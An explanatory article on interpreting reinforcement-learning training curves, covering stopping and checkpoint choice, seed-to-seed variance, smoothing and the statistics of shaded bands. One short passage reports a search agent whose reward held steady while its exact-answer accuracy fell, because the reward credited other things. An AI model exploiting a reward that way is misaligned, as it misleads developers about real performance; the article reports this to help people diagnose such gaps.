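# Reading reinforcement-learning training curves for deployment decisions: when to stop, what variance bands mean, and what one run can show

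## What a training curve records and which decisions rest on it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical reward for the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Engineers use the method to train game players, robot controllers and language models. A training curve plots the program's performance against how long it has trained. Engineers use these curves to decide when to stop training, which version to keep and whether that version is fit for use.

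A policy is the program's rule for choosing actions. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's weights. The recipe is everything the developer fixes before training (algorithm, settings, data, starting model), and a run is one execution of the recipe. A number called the seed initializes the run's random choices, so runs of the same recipe with different seeds differ only by chance. During a run, the training software saves copies of the policy, called checkpoints, and the developer eventually deploys one of them.

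### Two examples

Chowdhury and Joshi (2026), in *Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty*, trained a policy to land a simulated rocket. Twenty times per simulated second, the policy receives 29 numbers, such as height, speed, tilt and remaining fuel, and picks one of 18 combinations of thrust, pitch and roll. The simulator computes the result and returns a reward: a little for getting closer to the pad, penalties for excess speed, and a large bonus for a soft touchdown. After eight parallel copies of the simulator have together supplied about 4,096 decisions, the algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), updates the policy. It raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers that of actions that turned out worse, while discouraging large changes. The updated policy then makes the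 next 4,096 decisions. Training took 16 million decisions, or roughly 3,900 updates.

For a language model, the action is a piece of text. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. At each step the model writes 16 answers to each of 48 problems. The algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average of the 16 for the same problem, and makes the above-average answers more likely. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem at that step. The longest run took 7,400 steps and used 100,000 GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for one hour is one GPU-hour).

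In both cases the policy generates its own training data. Stable-Baselines3's *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks*, the advice page of a software library that Chowdhury and Joshi used, warns that a policy that collects poor data does not improve, so it keeps collecting poor data. This is one reason two runs of the same recipe can end with very different results.

### The axes

The horizontal axis measures the amount of training, and the choice of unit can change how learners compare. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) imagine two learners in one environment. One explores for 9,999 steps in its first episode (one attempt at the task), while the other finds the goal after 100. The explorer looks much faster on a plot against episodes, because it may be nearly optimal by its second attempt, but the difference might be small on a plot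 against steps. With language models, the choice is usually between update steps and computing time. Khatri and colleagues plot against GPU-hours, which shows that a schedule with less processor idle time reached about the same final level sooner. A plot against update steps would hide most of that gain.

The vertical axis varies more. The classical choice is the return, the sum of the rewards in an episode, often with later rewards counting for less. In a maze that Patterson and colleagues use, the only reward is a 1 at the goal, and each further step multiplies it by 0.99. An episode of $T$ steps then has a return of $0.99^{T-1}$, and a policy that needs 15 to 17 steps scores about 0.85. They plot each episode's return across all the steps it lasted, so the long flat stretch near zero early in their curve is a single data point from one very long episode.

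RLinf's *Training Metrics*, a documentation page for another reinforcement-learning framework, recommends the success rate (the share of episodes that succeed) over the return or the reward per step. RLinf divides the logged step reward by episode length, so a policy that always succeeds in 50 steps would log 0.02 and one that always succeeds in 100 steps would log 0.01, although both have a 100% success rate.

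A success rate also depends on how success is defined. Chowdhury and Joshi count a rocket landing as a success if the rocket is close enough to the centre of the pad and slow enough both vertically and horizontally. They set no limit on tilt, so one landing counted as a success even though the rocket touched down at an angle of more than 50 degrees.

For language models, the usual measure is the pass rate, the share of answers that are right. A variant, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. One measure can rise while the other falls. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about reinforcement learning on a small budget, describes training that raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three.

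### Training reward and held-out score

Most projects log two kinds of curve, training reward and held-out score. Training reward is what the policy earns on its training tasks while it learns. Logging it requires no extra evaluation, since the algorithm already uses those rewards. A held-out score comes from testing a checkpoint on tasks kept out of training or, in a simulator, on fresh random episodes. Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 problems and had the model answer each one 16 times after every 100 steps, so their longest run has about 74 held-out points.

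In simulated control, the tests are often much smaller. Stable-Baselines3 suggests 5 to 20 episodes per evaluation. If a policy succeeds half the time, its measured success rate over 20 episodes has a standard error (the typical error from testing so few episodes) of about 11 percentage points. A held-out curve built from such tests measures the right quantity, but imprecisely.

Training reward can understate a policy's performance because the policy is still exploring. To find better actions, it has to try some that it does not currently rate best, and many algorithms add random noise to its choices for this purpose. Stable-Baselines3 therefore calls the training curve a good proxy that nevertheless "underestimates the agent's true performance", and advises using a separate test environment. Training reward does not necessarily understate performance for language models. Zhu and Han (2026),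 in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, sampled answers with the same degree of randomness in training and testing, so exploration noise would not put their training reward below their test score.

Patterson and colleagues note that reward earned during learning is the right measure when the system will keep learning in use and every mistake counts. If the developer freezes the policy before deployment, the frozen policy's score matters instead. The two curves can look alike, so a reader has to check the caption to see which one is plotted.

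A changing mix of tasks is a bigger problem, because it can push the training curve up or down. Chowdhury and Joshi trained in stages. Over the first half of each stage, they steadily raised the limit on how severe the rocket's weather could be, then held it constant for the second half. A policy of constant skill would have earned less and less reward while the limit rose. In their second stage, the average reward recovered to around zero, then drifted negative towards the end. They list task mix, weather and the replaying of earlier tasks as possible causes, and say they cannot tell from the curve which was responsible. The rising weather limit probably didn't cause the late decline, since it had stopped rising by then, but a loss of skill is only one of the remaining explanations.

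Zhu and Han raised a small model's success rate without changing its weights by showing it part or all of a stronger model's solution as a hint. They used 147 mathematics problems that the small model had failed in all of 64 attempts. Without a hint, its chance of at least one right answer in eight tries was 2.2%. With a quarter of the solution it was 34.0%, and with all of it 85.4%. A training method that starts with full hints and withdraws them can therefore show a falling reward while the model improves, and one that adds hints can show a rising reward while the model gets worse. Zhu and Han kept 200 separate problems for testing.

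Some recipes change the task mix without anyone scheduling it, many of them by discarding problems on which all the answers earned the same reward, since the model can learn nothing from these. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) shows that the real share of a task type is then proportional to its planned share times the fraction of its problems with mixed results. Suppose a developer plans half mathematics and half programming. If 80% of the mathematics problems and 20% of the programming problems give mixed results, the real mix is 80 to 20. Later, when the model has mastered most of the mathematics and the fractions are 20% and 60%, the real mix is 25 to 75, although the plan is still half and half. In that paper's runs, nobody could reconstruct the real mix afterwards because the surviving logs did not identify the discarded problems. A curve that averages only over the remaining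 problems also cannot reach 100%, however good the model gets.

*Goldilocks RL* (2026) studies methods that pick training questions of suitable difficulty. It uses accuracy on validation questions to track learning progress, and average reward on the selected questions to describe which questions the method selected.

A gap between the curves can also mean that the reward no longer tracks what the developer wants. Verma trained a search agent whose reward stayed at 0.50 while its share of exactly right answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The reward also gave credit for things other than correct answers, and that credit kept the total level as accuracy fell.

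### Smoothing

Training curves are jagged, partly for reasons unrelated to the policy. *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) plots one raw point per update and attributes the large swings to the batches, which may mix tasks from different families. A low point in that plot may just reflect a hard batch. Most published curves are averaged to reduce this noise, usually with a moving average, in which each plotted value is the mean of the last few raw values.

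The table shows two invented runs, both steady at a score of 80 up to update 5. One then drops to 40 for two updates and recovers, while the other drops to 40 and stays there. The smoothed columns average the last five values.

| Update | Brief drop, raw | Brief drop, smoothed | Lasting drop, raw | Lasting drop, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 6 | 40 | 72 | 40 | 72 |
| 7 | 40 | 64 | 40 | 64 |
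| 8 | 80 | 64 | 40 | 56 |
| 9 | 80 | 64 | 40 | 48 |
| 10 | 80 | 64 | 40 | 40 |
| 11 | 80 | 72 | 40 | 40 |
| 12 | 80 | 80 | 40 | 40 |

On the smoothed curve, the brief 40-point drop appears as a 16-point dip, and the curve stays at its lowest for three updates after the policy has recovered. The lasting drop takes until update 10 to appear in full. At update 8, one policy is twice as good as the other, yet the smoothed curves differ by only 8 points. An alarm set at 60 would go off at update 6 on the raw values. On the smoothed values, it would go off at update 8 for the lasting drop and never for the brief one.

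Training software often smooths the reward curve before displaying it. By default, the mean episode reward that Stable-Baselines3 logs is an average over the last 100 episodes. In the final stage of the rocket training, an episode lasted about 500 decisions, so a window of that size would span about 50,000 decisions, or a dozen updates. Each point on such a curve averages the results of a dozen successive policies, so it is not the score of any one checkpoint. Chowdhury and Joshi plot individual episodes along with their rolling mean, so readers can see outliers that the mean smooths out.

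### Three decisions

Someone watching a run has to decide repeatedly whether to continue or stop. They must judge from an unfinished curve whether more training will bring enough improvement to justify it, or do harm. Software can also make this decision. For example, Stable-Baselines3 lets users attach a function that runs during training and can end it early.

The curve also informs the choice of checkpoint, since the last one is not always the best. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a 49-step run with a test on 81 validation prompts every five steps. The highest of the ten scores was 0.795, at step 25, and by step 45 the score had fallen to 0.629. Step 25 was chosen afterward, based on the same prompts that supplied the score, so 0.795 probably overstates that checkpoint's performance somewhat. The paper calls these measurements descriptive and not an independent confirmation.

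Deciding whether to deploy, unlike ranking checkpoints, requires an absolute measure of performance. A curve that understates two checkpoints from one run by the same amount can still rank them, but it can mislead a developer who requires, say, 95% success. In the last stage of the rocket training, the average reward settled around 9 to 10 units, which nobody could convert into a probability of landing. Chowdhury and Joshi therefore tested the finished policy separately over 100,000 episodes. It landed successfully in 96.656% of all episodes and in 84.93% of those in the most severe tenth of the weather range. An operator who expects storms needs the lower figure, which the training curve does not show.

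### A checkpoint or a recipe

"This method reaches 96%" can mean that one particular policy scores 96%, or that anyone who repeats the training should expect about 96%. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) calls the first a claim about an "artifact" and the second a claim about a "procedure". It studied BERT, an early language model not trained by reinforcement learning. Most published findings about BERT came from a few released checkpoints, so it was hard to tell which findings reflected the design and which were quirks of one copy. Sellam and colleagues therefore trained 25 copies that differed in their random starting weights and the order of their data. Patterson and colleagues make the same point with laboratory animals, noting that one rat's time in a maze isn't enough to support a claim about its subspecies.

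A little notation shows why the two claims need different evidence. The measured score of a checkpoint is

$$s = \mu + r + e,$$

where $\mu$ is the average that the recipe would give over very many runs, $r$ is how far this run happened to land above or below that average, and $e$ is the error from testing on finitely many tasks. The typical size of $e$ is the evaluation noise, and the typical size of $r$ is the run-to-run standard deviation. The quality of the checkpoint is $\mu + r$. More test episodes shrink $e$ and so pin down that sum, but no amount of testing on one checkpoint can split it into its parts. For that someone has to train again.

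The 100,000 rocket episodes give a 95% confidence interval from 96.543% to 96.766%, which is about as precise as anyone would need to fly this policy in this simulator. Chowdhury and Joshi state that the interval does not cover independently trained policies, so a user who plans to change the engine model and retrain has a sample of only one trained policy.

An average over several runs can also be mistaken for a measurement of one checkpoint. *ConvMemory v2* (2026), a paper about a system that retrieves passages from past conversations, reports a headline score of 0.6560, averaged over five seeds. The five-seed experiment did not save its checkpoints. Users can download a checkpoint exported later with the same recipe, and the paper tells them to expect a result consistent with the headline score but not identical to it. The average is therefore only indirect evidence about the downloadable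 checkpoint, although it is good evidence about the recipe.

*ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which trains language models to do machine-learning research, reports results for its primary checkpoint separately from results for repeated training runs. For the repeated runs, the researchers trained each of two model sizes with three seeds, tested every resulting checkpoint three times, and found mean gains of 4.4% and 4.0%. Three seeds are few, but they provide some evidence of how much results vary between training runs, which the primary checkpoint alone cannot provide.

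Careful testing of checkpoints can settle which one to choose and whether to deploy it, even if the run that produced it was lucky. Choosing between two algorithms, or promising that next quarter's retraining will work as well, depends on the training recipe. Whether to continue or stop a run depends on how that particular run will develop. Tests of its current checkpoint don't show this, and earlier runs of the same recipe are useful evidence only to the extent that this run resembles them.

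## Why repeated runs of the same recipe end in different places

Two runs of the same recipe usually produce different policies, and sometimes one is much better than the other. The differences start with random choices and rounding errors, many of them tiny, and can grow during training.

### Where chance enters

Some of the randomness in training is deliberate. A neural network that learns from scratch starts with random weights, and exploration adds random actions. Many algorithms also store past experience and learn from random samples of it, and the environment may be random too. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone, 2018) lists these four sources and an unintended fifth, the arithmetic of graphics processors.

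These processors add up many numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can change from one run to the next. Computers round intermediate results, so the order affects the total. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits computes (1000 + 4) + 4 as 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 both times, but it computes 1000 + (4 + 4) as 1010. Real processors keep more digits and make much smaller errors, but those errors are enough to make two runs with the same seed differ.

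Reinforcement learning on a language model usually starts from an existing model, so all the runs have the same initial weights. The runs differ in the order of the problems and in the text the model writes. At each position the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same model can therefore solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The reward can also be slightly random, since a program that needs almost all of its allowed time may pass its tests on an idle machine and fail on a busy one.

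### How small differences grow

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training data, so two runs whose policies differ also learn from different data. Two supervised learning runs train on the same fixed set of examples, though they may see them in a different order.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this a cascading effect, and one of their experiments shows it almost in isolation. They trained five policies to play Breakout, an Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball against rows of bricks. They used deep Q-learning, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. All five runs had the same starting weights, the same random exploration and a game without randomness, and differed only in rounding errors.

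For tens of thousands of steps, the five policies had identical experiences. Eventually the rounding errors grew large enough to change an action, which is easiest when two actions have almost equal estimates. The paddle then moved differently, the ball took another path, and the run stored different experience. Training on that experience moved its weights further from those of the other runs, which changed more of its actions. After 20 million steps, the scores had a mean of 126.5 and a standard deviation of 15.7, or 12% of the mean.

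With a language model, a rare success can set off a similar process. Suppose the model solves a problem in 5% of attempts and writes 16 answers to it, as in the training runs of Khatri and colleagues. The chance that at least one answer is right is $1 - 0.95^{16}$, or about 56%, which leaves a 44% chance that they all fail. Two identical copies of the model can easily diverge at this point, because one may have a correct solution to reinforce when the other has none. If the update raises the first copy's success rate to 10%, its chance of finding a right answer next time is 81%.

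Other features of training make runs end closer together. Each update averages over many problems, so luck on one problem has little effect on the update. A run that misses a solution now may find it on a later pass through the data, and on an easy task most runs end near the maximum score. It is hard to predict which effect will be stronger, so researchers have to repeat the training and measure the spread.

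### Evidence from games and simulated robots

The best-known demonstration is *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018). Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, ten times with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the curves in each group. The averages differed so much that a t-test, a standard test for a difference between two means, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. A reader who saw the averaged curves without labels would probably have concluded that one algorithm was better than the other.

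The p-value is hard to take literally because the test ran over the whole of training, and neighbouring points on a curve are not independent. Ten runs can also be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some of those splits will put most of the good runs in one group. The experiment therefore shows that averages over five runs can be badly misleading on this task, but not how often this happens.

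Nagarajan and colleagues then tested the other sources of chance one at a time. They first wrote a deterministic version of deep Q-learning, and five runs of it gave identical curves. For each source, they trained five policies with only that source allowed to vary. They tested every policy on 100 games with random moves turned off, so that differences in score came from differences between the networks.

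| What varied between the five runs | Mean final score | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as share of mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0 | 0% |
| Which past experience the algorithm sampled | 132.8 | 8.9 | 7% |
| Rounding on the graphics processor | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12% |
| Random exploration | 126.9 | 21.4 | 17% |
| Randomness in the game | 29.0 | 10.9 | 38% |
| Starting weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 44% |

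The random version of the game replaced the policy's chosen action with the previous action a quarter of the time. This made it a different game, so its mean score isn't comparable with the others.

The order of the rows is uncertain. With five runs per row, Nagarajan and colleagues found no significant difference in spread between starting weights and exploration, and the difference between starting weights and rounding was significant only at the 10% level. The sampling of past experience had the smallest spread at the end of training, but the largest (33.0) when they scored each run by its best checkpoint, because one network had peaked above 200. A clearer pattern is that in every group with any randomness, the runs stayed close together early on and spread apart as training continued.

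Some apparent differences between runs come from chance in testing. Clary, Tosch and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, trained ten policies with each of three algorithms on each of five Atari games, then tested every policy for 100 episodes. With one algorithm on Seaquest, all ten policies had similar spreads of scores. Testing each policy for only a few episodes could easily have made luck look like a difference between seeds.

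The average of a few games can be far from the true mean score. Clary and colleagues' PPO policies averaged 209.3 points on Breakout, with a standard error of 3.2. If that standard error was calculated from all 1,000 games, the standard deviation of single-game scores was about 100 points, and an average of five games would typically be off by about 45. Clary and colleagues also found real differences between policies, which were larger for some combinations of game and algorithm than for others.

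### Making runs more alike

Fixing some of the random choices can reduce the spread even when fixing them all is impossible. In the Breakout experiment, runs that differed only in rounding had about a third of the spread of runs with different starting weights. Nagarajan and colleagues see this as promising for robotics, where nobody can repeat physical conditions exactly.

Complete repeatability is easily lost. One deterministic program produced different curves on two different machines, and a new version of the underlying software can also change the curve.

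A run that repeats exactly can still have scored above the recipe's average by chance. The deterministic version scored 146.7 every time, but the same recipe averaged only 126.5 when rounding errors varied. A developer who had run the deterministic version five times would have seen no spread, and might have told a colleague retraining on another machine to expect 146.7. Fixing every seed helps with finding bugs and repeating a result exactly, but it doesn't show how far that result lies from the recipe's average.

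### Spreads measured in language-model training

Five papers from 2026 report how much repeated runs differed when language models were trained with reinforcement learning. *WinDOM* (Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues) has the simplest task, clicking on the part of a screen that an instruction describes. *SD-Search* (Ma, Liang and colleagues) trains a model to answer factual questions with a search engine, and *DAGent* (Liu, Sun and Tan) trains one for longer research tasks that need many searches. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues) covers competition programming. *MLToolBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues) trains a model to improve small machine-learning projects using diagnostic tools.

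All the scores are percentages, so the spreads are in percentage points.

| Study | Parameters | Task | Runs | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li Chen and colleagues | 2 billion | Clicking the right screen element | 3 | Range 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Ma and colleagues | 3 billion | Answering questions with a search engine | 5 | Standard deviation 0.8 on the average of seven tests, 0.6 to 2.8 on single tests |
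| Zheng and colleagues | 7 billion | Competition programming | 3 | Standard deviation about 0.7 to 1.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | 8 billion | Long research tasks | 3 | Standard deviation 1.0 to 3.0 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 32 billion | Competition programming | 3 | Standard deviation about 0.5 or less |
| Yu and colleagues | 35 billion | Improving machine-learning projects | 3 | Standard deviation 0.6 to 1.0 |

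Most of these spreads are around one point or less, which is small next to the 12% to 44% in most of the Breakout experiments. One reason is probably that the language models started from the same trained weights and already had much of the skill they needed. A one-point difference can still matter. When Liu and colleagues removed one component of their training method, scores fell by 1.6, 1.0 and 0.7 points on three tests. They trained the reduced version only once, and they describe their smaller differences as within seed noise.

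### Why the spreads differ

The size of the test explains part of the variation. The largest standard deviation in Ma and colleagues' results, 2.8 points, comes from a test with 125 questions, where it amounts to three or four questions. On their largest test, with 14,267 questions, the standard deviation was 0.8 to 0.9 points for the reinforcement-learning methods. That is more than 100 questions, so it probably reflects real differences between the policies.

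Averaging over several tests reduces the variation between runs less than it would if the scores varied independently. With seven independent scores, the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, but Ma and colleagues measured 0.8. This suggests that a run that does well on one test tends to do well on others, although five runs are too few to establish it.

Li Chen and colleagues tested one checkpoint three times on different processors and got identical scores, because the model always chose its most probable output. The differences between their runs therefore came from training. These differences were small, with a range of 0.4 points, or two clicks on a test of 510. The range of three normally distributed scores averages 1.7 standard deviations, so the ranges in the table correspond to standard deviations of roughly 0.2 to 0.5.

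The agreement between the runs of Yu and colleagues is harder to explain. Three runs of their main method scored 48%, 47% and 49% on a test with ten tasks, each attempted ten times. If a policy succeeded about half the time on every task, its score over those 100 attempts would have a standard error of 5 points. The error is smaller if a policy nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others, and using the same evaluation seeds for every policy may have reduced it further, but some of the agreement may be luck.

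Model size is another possible cause. Zheng and colleagues suggest that their 7-billion-parameter model varied more because smaller models are more sensitive to initialization. However, all their runs at each size started from the same checkpoint, so differences in initial weights cannot be the cause. Smaller models may be more sensitive to other sources of randomness, but the smallest model in the table has one of the smallest spreads.

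The table also leaves out some sources of randomness. The models for clicking, programming and machine-learning projects all went through supervised training before reinforcement learning, and the researchers did not repeat the supervised training for each seed. Someone who reruns the whole pipeline will repeat it, and should expect a larger spread in results.

For these reasons, a developer can't apply a figure from the table to another project. Even a change in the software around the model may matter. Liu and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model within several agent designs, which differ in how they divide up a task and manage the model's notes. On the same 100 test tasks, the standard deviation was 3.0 points for one design and 1.0 for another. In classical control, the task also makes a large difference. Henderson and colleagues found that PPO had a mean return of 3,043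 on HalfCheetah, with a 95% confidence interval from 1,920 to 4,165. That interval is almost nine times as wide as the one for a one-legged robot called Hopper, where the mean was 2,715 and the interval ran from 2,589 to 2,847.

These figures are also rough. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation estimated from three runs extends from about half to about six times the measured value. A measured 0.5 could therefore mean a true spread anywhere from about 0.3 to 3, and the threefold difference between the two agent designs could be chance.

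### Some measures depend on the seed much more than others

The largest spread in recent language-model work comes from a supervised experiment. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek by having them imitate worked solutions in Greek. Accuracy did not improve, so they built five more training sets over several weeks. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, which controlled the order of the data and the initial values of a small set of added weights.

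| Run | Overall accuracy | Logic score | Answers not in the requested format | Greek share of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 100% |
| 3 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 100% |

Overall accuracy varied across a range of 7.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. That range was larger than the effect of any measured change to the data or recipe. The training data were fixed, so the policy-generated data of reinforcement learning can't be the cause, and supervised training is not automatically more stable. Ma and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.7 points on the seven-test average for a method that used supervised training, against 0.8 for the methods trained by reinforcement. That gap is too small to show a difference in stability between the two.

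Logic accounts for about 7 of the 7.5 points between the first Greek run and the second, if the overall figure weights its three subjects equally. The logic questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown, and the score averages the success rates on these three classes. In one comparison, a change of seed cut the success rate on true statements from 84.7% to 17.3% without affecting the other two classes. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute this to a shift in the model's default answer from "true" to "unknown" rather than a loss of ability. A fall of that size lowers the logic score by about 22 points, which is close to the second run's drop in logic.

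This may explain why accuracy varied between runs but the language of reasoning didn't. When a model is almost equally likely to give either of two default answers, a small change in its weights can change its answers to many questions at once. The training examples all pushed the model towards reasoning in Greek, and every run reached the maximum on that measure.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret the result as an occasional failure that affects roughly one run in three. Three runs are too few to estimate that rate precisely, because one failure in three gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91%.

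In reinforcement learning too, one measure can stay steady across runs while another varies. When Zheng and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model with the full set of tests, three runs had a mean pass rate of 61.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. On hard problems, an average of 49.0% of programs crashed or gave a wrong answer, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. The two figures probably cover different sets of problems, because a 61.6% pass rate is impossible on a set where 49% of programs fail. The hard set is smaller, which accounts for some of the extra spread. A developer who mainly wants to avoid wrong answers on hard problems would still need to measure how much the failure rate varies between runs, because the steady pass rate doesn't show this.

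## What the shaded band around a curve means

When researchers repeat a recipe with several seeds, they usually plot the average of the runs as a line with a shaded band around it. The band can show either how precise the estimate of the recipe's average score is or how far a single run tends to land from that average. A researcher comparing two algorithms mostly needs the first kind, while a developer who will retrain once and deploy the result needs the second. Both kinds can be drawn the same way, but with 100 runs the second may be ten times as wide as the first.

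### One set of runs, several bands

Suppose five runs of a recipe end with scores of 0.90, 0.88, 0.91, 0.87 and 0.20, on a scale that stops at 1. Four runs worked and one failed. If $x_i$ is the score of run $i$ and $n$ is the number of runs, the mean is

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i = 0.752,$$

which is not close to the score of any run.

The standard deviation measures how far a typical run lies from the mean:

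$$\hat\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2} = 0.309.$$

A band of one standard deviation on each side runs from 0.44 to 1.06. According to *Statistical estimation and error bars*, a guide from the Python plotting library seaborn, such bars are always symmetrical and contain about 68% of the scores if the scores follow a normal distribution. The symmetry makes this band misleading at both ends, because the top is a score no run can reach and the bottom is more than twice the score of the failed run.

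The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.138.$$

The shaded band estimates how far the mean of five runs typically falls from the recipe's true average. It extends from 0.61 to 0.89 and contains only two of the five runs.

A confidence interval widens the standard error until it reaches a stated reliability. If many teams each trained five runs and computed a 95% interval, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true average. The usual formula is

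$$\bar{x} \pm t\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where the multiplier $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the number of runs. It is 4.30 for three runs, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten, and it approaches 1.96 as runs accumulate. The example gives 0.37 to 1.14. The formula assumes roughly normal scores, which these five are not, so the 95% is only nominal here.

Some papers, such as *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026), multiply the standard error by 1.96 regardless of the number of runs. The t multiplier is larger because a standard deviation estimated from a few runs is uncertain. If scores are normally distributed, an interval built with 1.96 contains the true average about 88% of the time with five runs and about 81% with three. A band of one standard error contains it about 63% of the time with five runs. Patterson and colleagues advise against plotting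 standard errors at all, because a standard-error band amounts to a confidence interval with a low confidence level that nobody chose.

The bootstrap does not assume normality. A program draws five scores at random from the five results, allowing repeats, and takes their mean. It does this perhaps 10,000 times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the means. For the example this is about 0.47 to 0.90, which stays on the scale. But about a third of the sets of five ($0.8^5$) leave out the failed run, and if all five runs had succeeded, none of the sets could have included a failure. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that bootstrap intervals for a single Atari task need at least 20 to 30 runs before they contain the true mean close to 95% of the time.

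A percentile range describes the runs themselves. The 5th to 95th percentile range covers the middle 90% of scores and can be lopsided if the scores are. With five runs there is no real 5th percentile, so software interpolates between the two lowest scores, usually giving 0.33 here. A tolerance interval is a range that should contain, with a given confidence, at least a given share of all future runs.

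| Band | In the example | Contains the failed run? | As runs accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ± standard deviation | 0.44 to 1.06 | No | Settles at the true spread |
| Mean ± standard error | 0.61 to 0.89 | No | Shrinks towards zero width |
| 95% t-interval | 0.37 to 1.14 | No | Shrinks towards zero width |
| 95% bootstrap interval | 0.47 to 0.90 | No | Shrinks towards zero width |
| 5th to 95th percentile | 0.33 to 0.91 | No | Settles at the true range |
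| Worst to best run | 0.20 to 0.91 | Yes | Can only widen |
| Tolerance interval (90% of runs, 95% confidence, normal scores) | −0.57 to 2.07 | Yes | Settles at the true range |

The standard error and the two confidence intervals estimate where the mean is, while the other bands describe the spread of individual runs. Readers can't tell which kind a plot shows from width alone, because a 95% t-interval is wider than a standard-deviation band with six runs or fewer and narrower with seven or more.

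The last row is absurd as a prediction, but it fairly represents how little we can infer about a sixth run from five runs and a wrong assumption of normality. A simpler calculation needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If runs are independent and ties don't occur, the next run lands between the worst and best of $n$ earlier runs with probability $(n-1)/(n+1)$, which is 2/3 for five runs.

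### When the runs fall into two groups

Results like those in the example are common. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on 59 simulated control tasks, with 100 runs per task for each of two algorithms. PPO trained for 10 million steps per run, and soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience, trained for 1 million. They scored each run by its average return over all of training. Only about 32% of the resulting sets of scores showed no significant departure from a normal distribution in a standard test at the 5% level. Many of the rest were skewed or had two peaks.

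In one task, the policy has to swing a hanging pendulum upright and hold it there. About 30% of the PPO runs failed. Their scores were all near zero, outside the band of one standard deviation around the mean.

The arithmetic makes this almost inevitable. Suppose a share $p$ of runs score 0 and the rest score 1. The mean is $1-p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The bottom of the band is above 0 whenever

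$$1-p > \sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

which holds whenever $p$ is less than one half. So if runs split cleanly into two groups, a standard-deviation band always leaves out the smaller group. With 30% failures the band runs from 0.24 to 1.16. A reader would see a wide band and might conclude that results vary a lot, but not that nearly a third of runs learn nothing.

The mean can also mislead when failure is the usual outcome. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, ran deep Q-learning 250 times on Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. About 70% of the runs clustered around a return of 20 and about 30% around 250. The mean, near 90, suggests a mediocre policy that still beats random behaviour, but most runs did no better than random. Someone who trained only three policies would have a 34% chance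 of getting three failures ($0.7^3$). Their plot would show a low mean with a narrow band, which would look like evidence that the recipe reliably fails.

The opposite mistake, trusting a narrow band from runs that happen to include no failures, is more dangerous for deployment. Without the fifth run, the worked example would have given a mean of 0.89 and a 95% t-interval from 0.86 to 0.92. In a real case from Patterson and colleagues' earlier guide to experiments, deep Q-learning did very badly in about 5% of runs on a navigation task called PuddleWorld. Their ten runs included no failures, which happens about 60% of the time at that rate. Because the data contained no failures, most of the confidence intervals they tried, including the t-interval and the bootstrap, were too optimistic and missed the true mean.

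### Ranges for the next run

Tanaka and Mahmood propose measuring spread by percentiles. Their measure, min-max IPR-90, is the distance from the 5th to the 95th percentile as a percentage of the task's full scale:

$$\text{IPR-90} = \frac{P_{95}-P_{5}}{M-m}\times 100\%,$$

where $P_{95}$ and $P_{5}$ are the two percentiles of the run scores and $M$ and $m$ are the highest and lowest possible scores. The five-run example has a value of about 57%. Dividing by the scale lets people compare tasks, though on 11 of the tasks nobody knows the limits. There Tanaka and Mahmood used the highest and lowest scores in their own experiments, so the percentages on those tasks depend partly on what else they happened to run.

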